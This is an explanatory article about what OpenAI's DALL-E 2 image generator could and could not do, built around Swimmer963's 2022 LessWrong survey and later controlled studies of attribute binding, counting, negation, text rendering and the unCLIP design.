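# What DALL-E 2 could and could not do: Swimmer963's 2022 survey and what later image models showed

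## What did Swimmer963 test, and what did DALL-E 2 do well?

DALL-E 2 is an image generator from OpenAI, the company behind the language model GPT-3. A user types a description, called the prompt, and gets back original images that match it. OpenAI announced the system on 6 April 2022 as a research project, and Kahn (2022), in *Move over, Photoshop*, reported that only a screened group of testers could use it. The first DALL-E, from January 2021, produced cartoonish images, often against a plain background. DALL-E 2 produced images that could pass for photographs, with shadows, reflections and blurred backgrounds. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, evaluators who compared the two models preferred the newer one at rates of 88.8% for photorealism and 71.7% for matching the caption. DALL-E 2 therefore seems to have improved more in realism than in following the prompt.

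DALL-E 2 is a diffusion model, meaning that it makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Conwell and Ullman (2022) explain in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* that developers train such a model by adding noise to real pictures and having it reconstruct the originals. The prompt guides the noise removal in the form of an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a text or an image. DALL-E 2 gets its embeddings from CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that gives similar ones to a picture and its matching caption.

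DALL-E 2 produced ten images for each prompt. According to Smithsonian magazine's *What Do WALL-E and Salvador Dalí Have in Common?*, Alex Nichol, an OpenAI researcher on the project, typed "a teapot in the shape of an avocado" for a reporter and got ten different avocado teapots. OpenAI had chosen the examples in its own announcement, though, so people without access could not easily tell how typical they were.

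### The trials and their limits

On 1 May 2022, Swimmer963, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, published *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, an informal survey of the model. Swimmer963 had received access earlier that week and had since spent probably dozens of hours on it. The purpose was partly to map the model's performance and partly, Swimmer963 admitted, to end up with some epic art. Swimmer963 writes fiction and wanted illustrations for it. The survey sorts its observations into strengths and weaknesses, shows the pictures alongside, and invites readers to send in prompts.

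Readers sent in a great many requests, and the comments became a second, much larger round of trials. Swimmer963 ran requests for an X-ray of a mermaid, a labelled gryphon skeleton, a human cell as a snow globe, and penguins playing poker in the manner of several painters. Swimmer963 often posted all ten results, which makes the comments a fairer sample than the main text, where the best fantasy art took the right prompts and some cherry-picking, as Swimmer963 acknowledges. This was normal among early users. *Playing with DALL·E 2*, another LessWrong user's account of the same preview, warns that there may be dozens of rejects behind one amazing picture.

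Whether picking the best image matters depends on what the system is used for. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) note that a graphic artist who will pick one image and edit it can reasonably judge the system by its best result out of ten. They want a much higher standard for AI trusted with safety-critical work. Swimmer963 mostly judged DALL-E 2 by the artist's standard.

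Swimmer963 also didn't score the results. The survey usually describes how well prompts worked with words like "often" and "sometimes" rather than with numbers. One exception is a reader's prompt for a die with a single spot on top, which came out right in one image of ten. The prompts reflected the interests of one fantasy writer and the people who commented, which is why Pikachu appears so often, and weren't chosen to cover the possible kinds of picture.

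Swimmer963 also reworded prompts freely. A request for a glass greenhouse with a forest inside, and people and drones flying about, at first produced neither people nor drones. Moving them to the front of the sentence brought them back. Drones in another picture became much easier to recognise once the prompt called them quadcopters. This was a sensible way to get good pictures, but it means that a success in the survey often belongs to the user and the model together. The failures are in one respect sturdier evidence, because several of them survived half an hour of coaxing by someone who badly wanted the picture. (Some other wording might still have worked. Nobody can try them all.)

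OpenAI's filters also restricted what testers could ask for. "Shooting" was a banned word, so a prompt about a honey badger shooting in for a wrestling takedown had to say it was jumping in instead. Marcus and colleagues could not ask for a tug-of-war, apparently because the term contains "war".

The restriction that most shaped the published record barred early users from sharing photorealistic images that included faces. One reader could not find this rule in OpenAI's public terms, and Swimmer963 replied that it was in a Google document that came with the email granting access. Jang (2022) confirmed in an official update of 18 May 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, that OpenAI had asked this of its early users and planned to keep asking. Jang presented the request as a precaution while the company worked on biases that the model had picked up from its training data.

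About a month later OpenAI dropped it. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* quotes an email to testers that attributes the change to two new safeguards against deceptive images. The system now rejected attempts to create the likeness of any public figure (previously it had blocked only political figures), and it refused uploads of human faces. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* includes a tester's announcement of the change, dated 21 June 2022.

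The rule kept some results out of Swimmer963's survey, published on 1 May. Swimmer963 ran a prompt for Elon Musk signing his name in American Sign Language but could not post the outcome. A request for a rebooted *Star Trek* produced so many photorealistic faces that Swimmer963 asked for a Miyazaki anime version instead. Marcus and colleagues similarly had a couple caught in the rain redrawn as an oil painting. Anyone who judged DALL-E 2 by the pictures in circulation in May 2022 would have underrated its ability to produce photorealistic images of people. In Swimmer963's experience, it could produce reasonable faces when a face was the centre of the picture, and it often produced realistic ones without being asked.

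Apart from the question of sharing faces, OpenAI had tried to stop the model from drawing real people's faces. Swimmer963 asked for screenshots from the second season of *Firefly*, a television series that had only one season. The lighting and scenery were recognisably from the show. The lead actor looked almost like Nathan Fillion, and his face was the same in all ten images.

### What came out well

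DALL-E 2 was most reliable on common stock-photo subjects. Swimmer963 got close-ups of cute animals that would have passed for real photographs in a social media feed, and plates of food styled like those at an expensive restaurant, though some included boiled eggs for no clear reason. Jewellery looked convincing in detail even when the model ignored part of the prompt. For example, a large pendant came out as amber or amethyst, seemingly at random. Clothes, especially women's, also looked good if the prompt included a phrase such as "displayed on a store mannequin", and wedding dresses looked even better. Single objects and close-ups came out better than wide scenes, though city skylines and nature photographs were tolerable if the viewer didn't inspect the textures.

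Swimmer963 guessed that DALL-E 2 does well when the internet has many similar pictures, and that wedding dresses benefit from being photographed well and looking rather alike. *Playing with DALL·E 2* started from nearly the same hypothesis and reported good-looking goldendoodle puppies whose front legs were slightly too long.

The guess is plausible, but some cases in the comments fit it badly. One reader asked for *Anomalocaris*, an extinct sea creature that artists have seldom drawn, flying through space. No image model this reader had tried before had produced a convincing one, and one kept producing lobsters. Another reader compared DALL-E 2's ten attempts with reconstructions of the animal's relatives and thought nearly all of them had the form right. The famous photograph of the V-J Day kiss in Times Square must be online in thousands of copies, yet DALL-E 2's version was much worse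 than the person requesting it had expected. That reader wondered whether OpenAI had removed duplicate images from the training data. Outsiders could not check, because OpenAI had not published the details of that data.

DALL-E 2 also did well with popular culture, especially films and books with film versions. It was very solid on Disney princesses and Tolkien. Swimmer963 found that if the model could draw a character or setting at all, it could usually redraw it in almost any art style. One reader asked for Shrek and Donkey in the style of the manga artist Hirohiko Araki and was delighted with the result. The model was less reliable with less famous material. Repeated attempts at Kyubey, a white cat-like creature from the anime *Puella Magi Madoka Magica*, produced pretty animals that never quite matched the character.

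DALL-E 2 could also imitate charcoal and pencil drawings, well-known painters and medieval illuminated manuscripts. Swimmer963 thought it did best at styles like impressionist watercolour, where imprecise detail matters less. The praise therefore calls for some caution, since a watercolour can hide errors, such as a smudged hand, that would be obvious in a photograph. Still, Marcus and colleagues, who had set out to find weaknesses, called the visual quality stunning and credited the system with catching the spirit of a style as well as its surface.

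Abstract prompts gave unpredictable results. Swimmer963 liked to enter a line of poetry or a song lyric followed by "digital art", and with patience got beautiful or very funny pictures. One reader supplied lines from Dante and from Macaulay's poem about Horatius at the bridge, and Swimmer963 called some of the Dante pictures gorgeous. DALL-E 2 could hardly fail such prompts, since nobody can say what the correct picture would be. Swimmer963 liked the advertisements in the style of surrealism best, and expected to click on at least 50% more online ads if DALL-E 2 made them all.

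One trial came closer to testing comprehension. Swimmer963 gave the model a list of eight objects: box, chair, computer, ceiling fan, lamp, rug, window and desk. Every image included at least seven of them in reasonable positions. The model also added a room with walls and a floor, which the prompt had not mentioned. Swimmer963 found this in some sense more impressive than a perfect art style. The result agrees with the observation by Marcus and colleagues that when a caption names only two or three objects, nearly all images include all of them. But these eight objects often appear together in photographs of rooms, and the prompt did not specify their arrangement. A model that had learned what furnished rooms usually contain would do well here even if it could not put the box on the desk when told to.

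### Style and content

Changing the style of a picture could also change the things in it. Swimmer963 asked for a coffee shop scene as painted by Alphonse Mucha, the Art Nouveau artist, and for the same scene as a Miyazaki anime. In the Mucha version, the woman wore a long flowing period dress and sat in what looked more like a lady's parlour than a café. In the anime version, she usually wore a casual sweatshirt. A human illustrator could keep the sweatshirt and change only the line and colour, but DALL-E 2 had learned from captioned pictures in which Art Nouveau brushwork and period dresses appear together.

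A reader objected that the comparison was unfair because Mucha would choose the contents of a painting "by Mucha", so a parlour was a reasonable answer to that prompt. A pure test of style would need the wording "in the style of". Swimmer963 accepted the point and ran that version, with a woman at a laptop wearing headphones. Swimmer963 thought the result was fine, but much less in the style the prompt had asked for.

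The same thing happened with films. Swimmer963 noticed that asking for an image "in the style of" a film studio and asking for a "screenshot from" one of its movies often gave very different results, and that naming Miyazaki worked better than asking for anime in general. The comments include a small comparison using the poker-playing penguins. "In the style of The Simpsons" produced a fairly generic cartoon, while "Screenshot from The Simpsons TV show" produced something perhaps closer to the programme but less consistent in its details.

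Swimmer963 suspected that the prompt "Pixar style" drew on shorts and illustrations that lack the familiar look of the films. A commenter similarly suggested that "in the style of" produces images resembling imitators' work, while "by" produces images closer to the artist's own. For anime, Swimmer963 blamed the amount of poor anime art online. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a model trained on bad anime would draw bad anime, whereas DALL-E 2 drifted toward video-game graphics and photographs of people in costume, as if its training data had contained hardly any anime. The second commenter's argument seems better, but it is still an inference from outputs.

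A prompt's content could also influence the style of the images. Marcus and colleagues noticed that the ten images for any one of their captions shared a single artistic style, even when the caption named none. For example, they asked for Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington did chin-ups, without specifying a style, and all ten images resembled the work of early nineteenth-century cartoonists.

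### Why the survey found readers

LessWrong's moderators curated the survey, meaning they featured it for the whole site. Their previous choice was Buck (2022). *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* urged more people to study AI models as psychologists study people, by observing their behavior without examining their internals. The moderator who wrote the curation notice called Swimmer963's survey a great demonstration of that idea, but was not yet convinced that such work would prove especially fruitful. Still, trials like these gave a better sense of where the technology stood than the samples that companies publish at a launch.

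Marcus and colleagues cited the survey in an academic paper within days, as the work of a user willing to spend far more time and effort than they had on getting a suitable image. Conwell and Ullman, two Harvard psychologists, cited its "informal tests" at the end of July. Both groups were interested in the second half of the survey, which lists what DALL-E 2 got wrong.

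## What could DALL-E 2 not do?

Swimmer963 was somewhat disappointed by how badly DALL-E 2 handled complex scenes. *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* lists weaknesses with pairs of characters, backgrounds, unfamiliar objects, spelling, faces and the editing tools. The list doesn't include failures with counting and negation, which come from prompts that readers suggested in the comments. By the end of 2022, several research groups had run controlled tests relevant to many of these problems.

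### Traits on the wrong character

DALL-E 2 could give one character a list of specific traits without much trouble, but with two characters it mixed the lists up. Swimmer963 wanted a scene from a piece of fan fiction set in Valdemar, the fantasy world of Mercedes Lackey's novels. The images showed two people in a room with a window and either a bed or a chair, but with the wrong combinations of age, gender and hair colour in the wrong places. The model also blended Captain America and Iron Man together, although it could draw each superhero separately. One reader noticed that Captain America's round shield was still almost perfect across the whole set of images.

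Researchers call the missing skill attribute binding, which means giving each property in a prompt to the right object. Swimmer963 suspected that DALL-E 2 had "two characters" and a separate list of traits, which it assigned mostly at random. If so, it would always succeed with two people who differ only in hair colour, because either assignment produces one person with red hair and one with blue. It would get a red-haired man and a blue-haired woman right half the time, and a pair who also differed in age a quarter of the time. This fits Swimmer963's experience that the model could handle pairs who differed in exactly one trait.

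A later test suggests that random assignment of details to characters was only part of what happened. Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) ran 40 sets of prompts covering eight kinds of grammar and judged the results themselves, usually with four images per prompt. Five of the prompts joined two full clauses with "and", one for each character. DALL-E 2 scored 0% on four of these and got the fifth, a woman eating a red apple and a man eating a green one, right every time. For "the man is drinking water and the woman is drinking orange juice", all four images showed both people drinking orange juice. If DALL-E 2 had randomly assigned one drink to each person, the man would have had water about half the time. It seems instead to have repeated the juice for both people. Three similar prompts left out the second verb, and DALL-E 2 scored 50% on two of them. In one of those two, about a man eating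 a sandwich and a woman an apple, the woman had the sandwich in half the images, as expected from random assignment.

Copying also explains another of Swimmer963's complaints, that details requested for one part of an image spread to other parts. A request for a girl with pink hair was likely to turn the walls or her clothes pink. Several Rapunzels wore gowns apparently made of hair, and in one image for "Goldilocks and the three bears", Goldilocks seemed to be part bear. In an example from the comments, a prompt for a man in a blue shirt walking down a dark hallway produced a hallway with blue lighting.

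Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, tested this leakage by comparing prompts that might cause it with nearly identical control prompts that should not, generating 12 images for each. All 12 images for "a fish and a gold ingot" contained a golden fish, and none of the 12 for "a fish and an ingot" did. Over six such pairs, the shared property appeared in 97.2% of the test images and 15.2% of the controls. In ten further pairs, the name of one object altered another object. For example, "a zebra and a street" produced a pedestrian crossing in ten of 12 images, while a zebra and a gravel street never did. Over these ten pairs, the effect appeared in 92.5% of the test images and 6.6% of the controls.

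The survey lacked the controls that Rassin and colleagues used, so its pink walls might just be what DALL-E 2 usually drew behind young girls. But Rassin and colleagues built their prompts to provoke the effect, so 97.2% is not the rate at which an ordinary user would have seen it. They also found that the model often drew both meanings of an ambiguous word. When asked for a bat flying over a baseball stadium, it drew a wooden bat as well as the animal in 11 of 12 images. More explicit wording usually prevented this, and "a fruit bat" produced only the animal.

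Rewording the prompt didn't reliably stop DALL-E 2 from mixing up characters' traits. One reader suggested describing everything twice in different words, and Swimmer963 tried it on a tribesman with a robot panther. The longer prompt got more of the details into the image, but DALL-E 2 still swapped traits between the man and the panther. It did better with a battle of good versus evil, where good tended to look like a knight and evil like a demon. A reader's explanation was that traits which usually go together are easier to keep together.

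### Arranging a scene

Someone on Twitter had failed to get DALL-E 2 to draw two dogs dressed as Roman soldiers on a pirate ship, looking at New York City through a spyglass. Swimmer963 took this as a challenge and spent half an hour trying. DALL-E 2 drew New York with a pirate ship, or dogs in Roman uniform with spyglasses, but not both in one image. It could draw generic backgrounds such as a landscape or library shelves, though it tended to scramble the fine details when the background wasn't the main subject.

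Marcus and colleagues asked for scenes of similar difficulty. They wrote 14 captions to test what they guessed were the model's weak points, after dropping two others when they checked how easily Google could find matching pictures. For 5 of the 14, at least one of the ten images was fully correct, but no caption had all ten correct. One caption described a donkey and an octopus holding the two ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every image contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some creature with many legs, but none got more than one of the stated relations right. Another caption described an elephant behind a tree, with its trunk showing on one side and its back legs on the other. Half the images put the elephant behind the tree, and one had it in the right position.

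These results agree with the survey that DALL-E 2 usually drew the requested objects but often arranged them wrongly. It also consistently drew a kitchen stool from above when told to, which the three authors had expected to be hard. Because the captions were chosen for their difficulty and only the authors judged the results, the test shows that the failures exist but not how common they were.

Conwell and Ullman used much simpler prompts and had other people judge the images. They wrote 75 prompts, such as "a box on a knife", by combining 15 basic relations with things picked at random from a list of 12, including a box, a knife, a robot and an iguana. Some relations were physical (in, on, under, tied to) and others were between agents (pushing, kicking, helping), and each was used in five prompts. They kept the first 18 images for each prompt, 1,350 in all, and showed them in grids to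 169 participants, who selected every image that matched the prompt.

On average, participants accepted 22.2% of the images. They accepted 28.4% for relations involving agents and 16.9% for physical relations, and no single relation scored significantly above 50%. The score for agents may be too high, because a participant who sees one robot touching another could decide that it might be helping.

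Scores varied widely between prompts that used the same relation. Participants accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 also easily drew a spoon in a cup but could not draw a cup on a spoon. Children touch bowls in many photographs, and Conwell and Ullman suspected that the model was reproducing familiar combinations. This would also explain the well-arranged furniture in Swimmer963's room of eight objects.

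Good images were concentrated in certain prompts, so picking the best of ten worked less reliably than it would have if every image had the same independent 22% chance of being right. In that case, more than nine prompts in ten would have yielded at least one good image. In practice, a user with a common request could get several good images, while a user who wanted the iguana might have to look through dozens to find one. However, random pairing produces many scenes that hardly anyone would request, so 22.2% probably understates how well DALL-E 2 served its actual users.

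A passive sentence could also make DALL-E 2 leave someone out, even when the caption was short. When Leivada and colleagues entered "the plate was broken by the woman", none of the four images had a woman in it. Similar captions about a man breaking a glass, a jar and a flowerpot produced a man in only one of 12 images. The model did no better when captions reversed who did what. Leivada and colleagues accepted one of the eight images for a dog chasing a man and a man chasing a dog. Gary Marcus worked on both this test and the one with 14 captions, so the two are not fully independent, but the responses of Conwell and Ullman's participants support the same conclusion.

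### Unfamiliar objects and unusual uses

DALL-E 2 could not draw an Otto bicycle, a Victorian machine with two wheels side by side and the rider between them. A friend of Swimmer963's wanted one for a book cover, but repeated attempts failed, and Swimmer963 found the results both hilarious and concerning. Describing the bicycle didn't help, though Swimmer963 was pretty sure a six-year-old could draw it from a verbal description. DALL-E 2 could, however, draw a recognisable chair in several dozen artistic media.

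DALL-E 2 struggled when a prompt used familiar objects in an unusual way. Swimmer963 asked for a dress made of Kermit the Frog plushies on a store mannequin, and repeatedly got a Kermit plushie wearing a dress. Swimmer963 also spent at least half an hour trying to get a woman whose eyes, and only her eyes, were full of stars, but even the closest result didn't match the prompt. Swimmer963 described the model as sliding back toward the expected image.

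Controlled tests found failures similar to the Kermit dress. Marcus and colleagues asked for someone paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter. All ten images contained a pizza and a quarter, and most of the pizzas were quite small, but none of the images showed a giant coin. The prompt for a cup on a spoon failed in much the same way. In each case DALL-E 2 drew the right objects but put them in a more ordinary relation than the prompt described.

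Readers found that DALL-E 2 also depicted some events incorrectly. When asked for pages from a flip book of a water glass spilling, it produced neither a recognisable flip book nor a plausible spill. One reader was surprised that the glass wasn't even tipping over. Swimmer963 added that the model also got slightly wrong how Olympic swimming works.

### Spelling, faces and hands

"DALL-E can't spell," Swimmer963 wrote, though it could consistently write "STOP" on a stop sign. A request in the comments for a misspelled stop sign just produced more stop signs, which suggests that the model had learned the four letters as part of the sign's appearance and couldn't spell the word. Elsewhere the letters were mostly recognisable, and their order was closer to English than a random sequence would be. One reader said that DALL-E 2's image of the Wikipedia home page was what text looks like in dreams.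 Putting the wanted word in quotation marks made little difference. Another reader tried to get "CHUNTED" onto a DJ's T-shirt and failed.

Marcus and colleagues saw the same thing when they asked for pictures of Supreme Court justices playing baseball against the FBI. DALL-E 2 added its own captions, all gibberish.

According to the survey, faces looked good at the centre of a picture but much worse in a crowd. In *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark* (Petsiuk, Siemenn and colleagues, 2022), 20 graduate students in AI rated pictures from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, an openly available competitor, on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave 3,600 ratings across three tasks, each with three levels of difficulty and ten prompts per level. DALL-E 2's normalised rating for faces was 93.5% at the easy level, where the prompt gave one person one or two features, and 74.3% at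 the medium level, where it described one or two people, each with their own features.

The hard prompts described groups of more than two people, with more than two features for each and awkward poses or lighting, and DALL-E 2 scored 77.2% on them. The survey was therefore right that a single face was easiest, but perhaps too pessimistic about groups. It was also written months earlier, and OpenAI had kept changing the system. These percentages are not comparable with Conwell and Ullman's, because a rating from 1 to 5 gives credit for a partly correct picture, while their participants had to accept or reject each image. DALL-E 2 scored higher on the hard prompts than on the medium ones in all three tasks, so the levels didn't rank the prompts by difficulty for it. Stable Diffusion scored lower on the hard ones each time.

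DALL-E 2 drew hands well in a few familiar activities. When Swimmer963 tried to depict a bard, the hands on the musical instrument were surprisingly good. It did worse with American Sign Language. For the sign meaning "thank you", it drew hands with six fingers, a finger with two tips and another with an extra joint. Most of the hands resembled the sign for "I love you", which one reader thought might be among the signs most often pictured.

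### Counting and negation

The counting trials began when a reader asked for five squares in a row, each after the first with twice the area of the one to its left. DALL-E 2 failed, and it failed again when Swimmer963 simplified the prompt to a horizontal row of five squares. It also could not draw a red die with six spots on top. The reader then asked for a single spot, which worked in one image of ten. One of the failed images had nine spots on top.

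Another LessWrong user, DirectedEvolution, followed this up in July 2022 with *Making DALL-E Count*, which found the model fairly reliable when asked for one to three objects. When asked for eight, it drew eight in about 20% of the images and nine even more often, perhaps because objects so often appear in three-by-three grids.

Petsiuk and colleagues found a similar drop. DALL-E 2's rating for counting was 91.8% with one to three objects and 51.4% with four to ten. It was 54.0% for larger numbers, which came with an extra condition, such as twelve boats in three rows. "Can't count to five" is a fair summary of the comments, though small numbers usually worked. A die is also a hard test, because the spots have to be right on one particular face of a small object that normally shows several faces.

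The comments also revealed a problem with negation. One reader proposed "A drawing of an animal which has no resemblance to a cat", and Swimmer963 reported that DALL-E 2 couldn't really follow the negation. Another reader wondered whether the model had interpreted the sentence as irony. Someone else predicted that leaving something out of a picture, such as the sheets on a bed, would be easier for it.

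The controlled tests only partly support that prediction. All four of Leivada and colleagues' images for "a tall woman without a handbag" showed a handbag. Two of the four images for a rainy street without cars had no cars, and three of the four for a boy's green T-shirt without red buttons had no red buttons. But few green T-shirts have red buttons, so the last result is weak evidence that the model responded to "without".

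Such results could be unstable. When Marcus and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for a photograph of a couple caught in the rain with no umbrellas, eight of the ten images had no umbrella. They got five right when they asked for an oil painting, but only two when they repeated that caption in the same or nearly the same words. Ten images are enough to show that DALL-E 2 sometimes ignored a "no", but far too few to show how often. Many of the rates in the survey's comments have the same limitation.

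### The edit and variations tools

Users could highlight one region of a picture and rewrite the description, and DALL-E 2 would redraw only that region. Swimmer963 used this to add a top to a dress that had come out without one. The tool often appeared to do nothing, and occasionally the result was bizarre. When Swimmer963 selected the computer in the room of eight objects and asked for it to levitate, a levitating fan and a levitating box appeared instead. Material from the whole prompt had leaked into the selected area, much as pink leaked from hair to walls.

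The variations tool made images similar to a chosen one. Swimmer963 found that the variations almost always fitted the original prompt less well, and very rarely fixed a flawed detail such as a face.

Google researchers later tested the edit tool against one of their own in *Imagen Editor and EditBench* (Wang, Saharia et al., 2022). They prepared 240 images, each with a region to fill in and three prompts of varying detail, and used DALL-E 2 through its public website in October 2022. For the most detailed prompts, raters comparing results side by side thought Google's editor followed the text better in 77% of cases. Google also built the benchmark, and half of the images came from its own image generators, so the margin deserves some caution.

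Raters checked whether each object and property was present, and whether each property was on the right object. All the editors did much worse when a prompt listed several objects with properties than when it named one, which supports Swimmer963's suspicion that the edit tool shared the model's trouble with assigning traits. As a group, the editors were weaker at lettering than at objects, and weaker at number and shape than at colour, material and size, but DALL-E 2 came within one percentage point of Google's editor at counting.

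## Why did it fail, and did the failures show a limit of AI?

OpenAI had described several of these failures before Swimmer963 tried the model. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) described the design behind DALL-E 2 and reported that it was weak at binding attributes to objects, producing legible text and rendering fine detail. The paper called the design unCLIP because it reverses CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into an embedding.

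### From caption to picture

The system works in four steps:

1. The caption goes to a model called the prior, which has about a billion parameters. The prior also receives CLIP's embedding of the caption.
2. Starting from noise, the prior produces a CLIP image embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that stands for a picture nobody has drawn yet. It produces two of these, and the system keeps the one that better matches the embedding of the caption.
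3. The decoder draws a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, guided by the image embedding and the caption. It is a modified version of GLIDE, OpenAI's earlier diffusion model, and has 3.5 billion parameters.
4. Two smaller diffusion models, the upsamplers, enlarge the picture to 256 by 256 pixels and then to 1,024 by 1,024. They work without the caption, which made no difference to them in OpenAI's trials.

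Ramesh and colleagues summarise the process in an equation:

P(x|y) = P(x|z,y) P(z|y)

Here y is the caption, x is an image and z is that image's CLIP embedding. The vertical bar means "given", so P(x|y) is the probability of getting image x from caption y. P(z|y) describes the prior, which picks an embedding to suit the caption. P(x|z,y) describes the decoder, which draws an image to suit the embedding and the caption. The two probabilities multiply because CLIP assigns exactly one embedding to each image, so the system has to pick that embedding before it can draw the image.

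If the embedding leaves something out, the decoder can get it only from the caption. OpenAI kept GLIDE's method of feeding the caption to the decoder, hoping it would supply what CLIP missed, such as which colour belongs to which object, but it helped little.

### OpenAI's explanations

The example for attribute binding was "a red cube on top of a blue cube", which unCLIP got wrong more often than GLIDE did. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that a CLIP embedding doesn't explicitly tie properties to objects. It might encode red, blue and two cubes, but not which cube is red. To check, they encoded existing pictures as embeddings and had the decoder redraw them. The decoder mixed up the colours of two objects in two examples and their relative sizes in a third. Since these trials skipped the prior, a misread caption can't be the whole explanation.

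DALL-E 2's variations tool worked in much the same way, by encoding a picture as an embedding and decoding it with some randomness. Anything missing from the embedding could change between variations. When Swimmer963 uploaded pictures to make variations for a reader, the tool received no prompt. This probably explains why variations usually fitted the original prompt less well.

OpenAI suggested two causes for the garbled writing. The embedding may not record exactly how the words in a picture are spelled. The model also receives its captions as tokens, numbered chunks of text that are often whole words. A token's number doesn't indicate its spelling, so the model has to learn from training images what each token looks like written out. It can learn "STOP" from many pictures of stop signs, but there are hardly any images from which it could learn "CHUNTED".

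One of Swimmer963's readers suggested a way to test the second cause. If tokens were the problem, single letters and digits should come out better than words. Swimmer963 tried "The letter A" and then "The letters X Y and Z", and reported that the model was starting to get confused by the second prompt. Each of those letters is presumably its own token, so the model didn't have to work out any spelling, and tokens can't have been the only problem.

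The lack of detail in complex scenes has a simpler explanation, which is the small size of the decoder's picture. It is only 64 by 64 pixels, and the upsamplers enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024. A face one tenth as wide as the picture starts out about six pixels across, and the upsamplers have to add the rest of its detail. Ramesh and colleagues expected a larger decoder picture to help, but to require more computing power.

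All of this describes the models in the paper. The version Swimmer963 used was similar in size, but OpenAI had modified its architecture and trained it for longer on a larger dataset.

### Did DALL-E 2 assign traits at random?

An embedding that lists traits without their owners would fit Swimmer963's guess that DALL-E 2 assigned traits to characters mostly at random. As an illustration, suppose a prompt describes two characters who differ in k traits, each with two possible values, such as old and young. If the model assigns each trait's values to the characters independently and at random, with equal odds, there are 2^k equally likely results. Two of them are correct, because the characters may appear in either order, so the chance of a correct pair is 2/2^k = 1/2^(k−1). Each further trait halves the chance, which gives the earlier figures of a half for two traits and a quarter for three.

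If the prompt also specifies where each subject goes, position counts as another trait. The red cube and the blue cube differ in colour and position, so assigning these traits at random would be right half the time.

The illustration explains why getting a single difference right was no evidence of binding, but it also makes DALL-E 2 look better than it was. With three traits, about 94% of batches of ten would contain at least one correct image, and with position as a fourth trait about 74% would. Swimmer963 would then probably have got the Valdemar characters right within a few batches, yet described the model as lost. (The scene had other requirements too, so this is only suggestive.)

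Coin flips also can't explain traits that spread to both objects, like the gold in Rassin and colleagues' fish prompt, or missing details. When Marcus and colleagues asked for a red basketball with flowers on it in front of a blue one with a similar pattern, one of the ten images was correct, and most of the others left something out.

Another prompt from Rassin and colleagues fits the idea of an embedding between caption and picture rather well. They asked for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", and DALL-E 2 drew both a crane (the bird) and a construction crane, although the prompt didn't contain the word "crane". This didn't happen when they replaced the description with "a bird". They concluded that the model first maps a description to concepts and then draws them. They did not settle whether the fault lay in encoding the text, generating the image, or both.

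### Gwern's argument for scaling

A LessWrong reader asked how many of the weaknesses more computing power and training data would solve. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, replied in the comments that known techniques could solve all of them, and later republished the answer as *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*. According to Gwern, no kind of deep learning had clearly stopped improving with model size, so developers could spend ten times as much on computing without wasting the money. The evidence for diffusion models was thin. Gwern knew of one older study of how they improve with size, in which the gains tailed off slightly, and Gwern attributed this to poorly chosen settings.

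Gwern then went through Swimmer963's list and called anime and realistic faces "purely self-imposed problems". Gwern argued that writing text in images couldn't be hard in itself, because the first DALL-E had put legible if imperfect text on teapots and storefronts, and much smaller models did it well. Either unCLIP had made it worse or OpenAI had trained on too few pictures with words in them. Gwern suggested testing GLIDE on its own, which should write much better if unCLIP was the cause but not if the data was. Missing data would be easy to supply by pasting random text onto random images.

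For complex scenes, Gwern blamed unCLIP outright. The objects themselves usually looked fine and were just in the wrong arrangement, as if CLIP had handed GLIDE the wrong blueprint. There were three reasons to expect this:

- An embedding has a fixed length, while a prompt can go on adding details.
- CLIP learns by matching pictures with captions. It seldom meets two pictures that contain the same objects in different relations, with captions that say so. It can therefore match most pairs correctly without learning how a red box on a blue box differs from a blue box on a red one.
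- CLIP's text encoder was small and had learned language only from short captions. Gwern expected a real language model in its place to go a long way toward solving all sorts of problems.

Not all of this is scaling, because replacing CLIP's text encoder with a language model changes the design, even if both parts already exist. If that change fixed the failures, it would confirm that they were shallow, but it wouldn't show that a larger DALL-E 2 with the same design would have overcome them. Gwern also made a stronger prediction, that with enough scaling the basic models would be good enough without unCLIP.

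### How good was the case against unCLIP?

The main evidence was OpenAI's comparison of unCLIP with GLIDE. Raters saw a caption with one picture from each system and chose the better match. They preferred unCLIP 45.3% of the time, plus or minus 3 points, which is a small but real deficit. The two systems were nearly level on photorealism, where raters preferred unCLIP 48.9% of the time.

In return, unCLIP produced more variety. Raters judged its sets of images more diverse than GLIDE's 70.5% of the time. The difference comes from how the two models respond to guidance, a setting that pushes an image closer to its prompt and usually makes the results more alike. When Ramesh and colleagues increased the guidance on a prompt for a green vase of red roses, GLIDE's pictures converged on one camera angle, colour and size, while unCLIP's stayed varied because each embedding had already fixed the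 content of its picture.

An average over many captions is a poor measure of binding, because many captions contain nothing that a model could swap. The published comparison with GLIDE tested binding only with the prompt about the two cubes, as Gwern acknowledged. GLIDE did better on that prompt, but the result didn't show how it would do with a cup on a spoon.

Gwern also suggested letting users bypass unCLIP and draw with GLIDE directly. This would have required the separate GLIDE model, which OpenAI had, because switching off unCLIP's image embedding would not have been enough. When Ramesh and colleagues gave their decoder only the caption, its pictures were clearly the worst of the three methods they compared, because it had seldom worked from the caption alone in training.

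Gwern also understated the size of the text encoder. The figure in the comment, 0.06 billion parameters, was for the base version of CLIP. The encoder in the unCLIP paper had 24 layers and a width of 1,024, or roughly 0.3 billion parameters, and the prior and the decoder each processed the caption with its own wider network. But these networks had also learned from captions, so the complaint about how the system learned language still applies.

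Evidence from outside OpenAI supported part of the case against CLIP. Marcus and colleagues cite Winoground, a benchmark by Thrush and colleagues in which a model must match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in a different order. Neither CLIP nor any of the other leading models tested did significantly better than chance, so the problem was not limited to CLIP.

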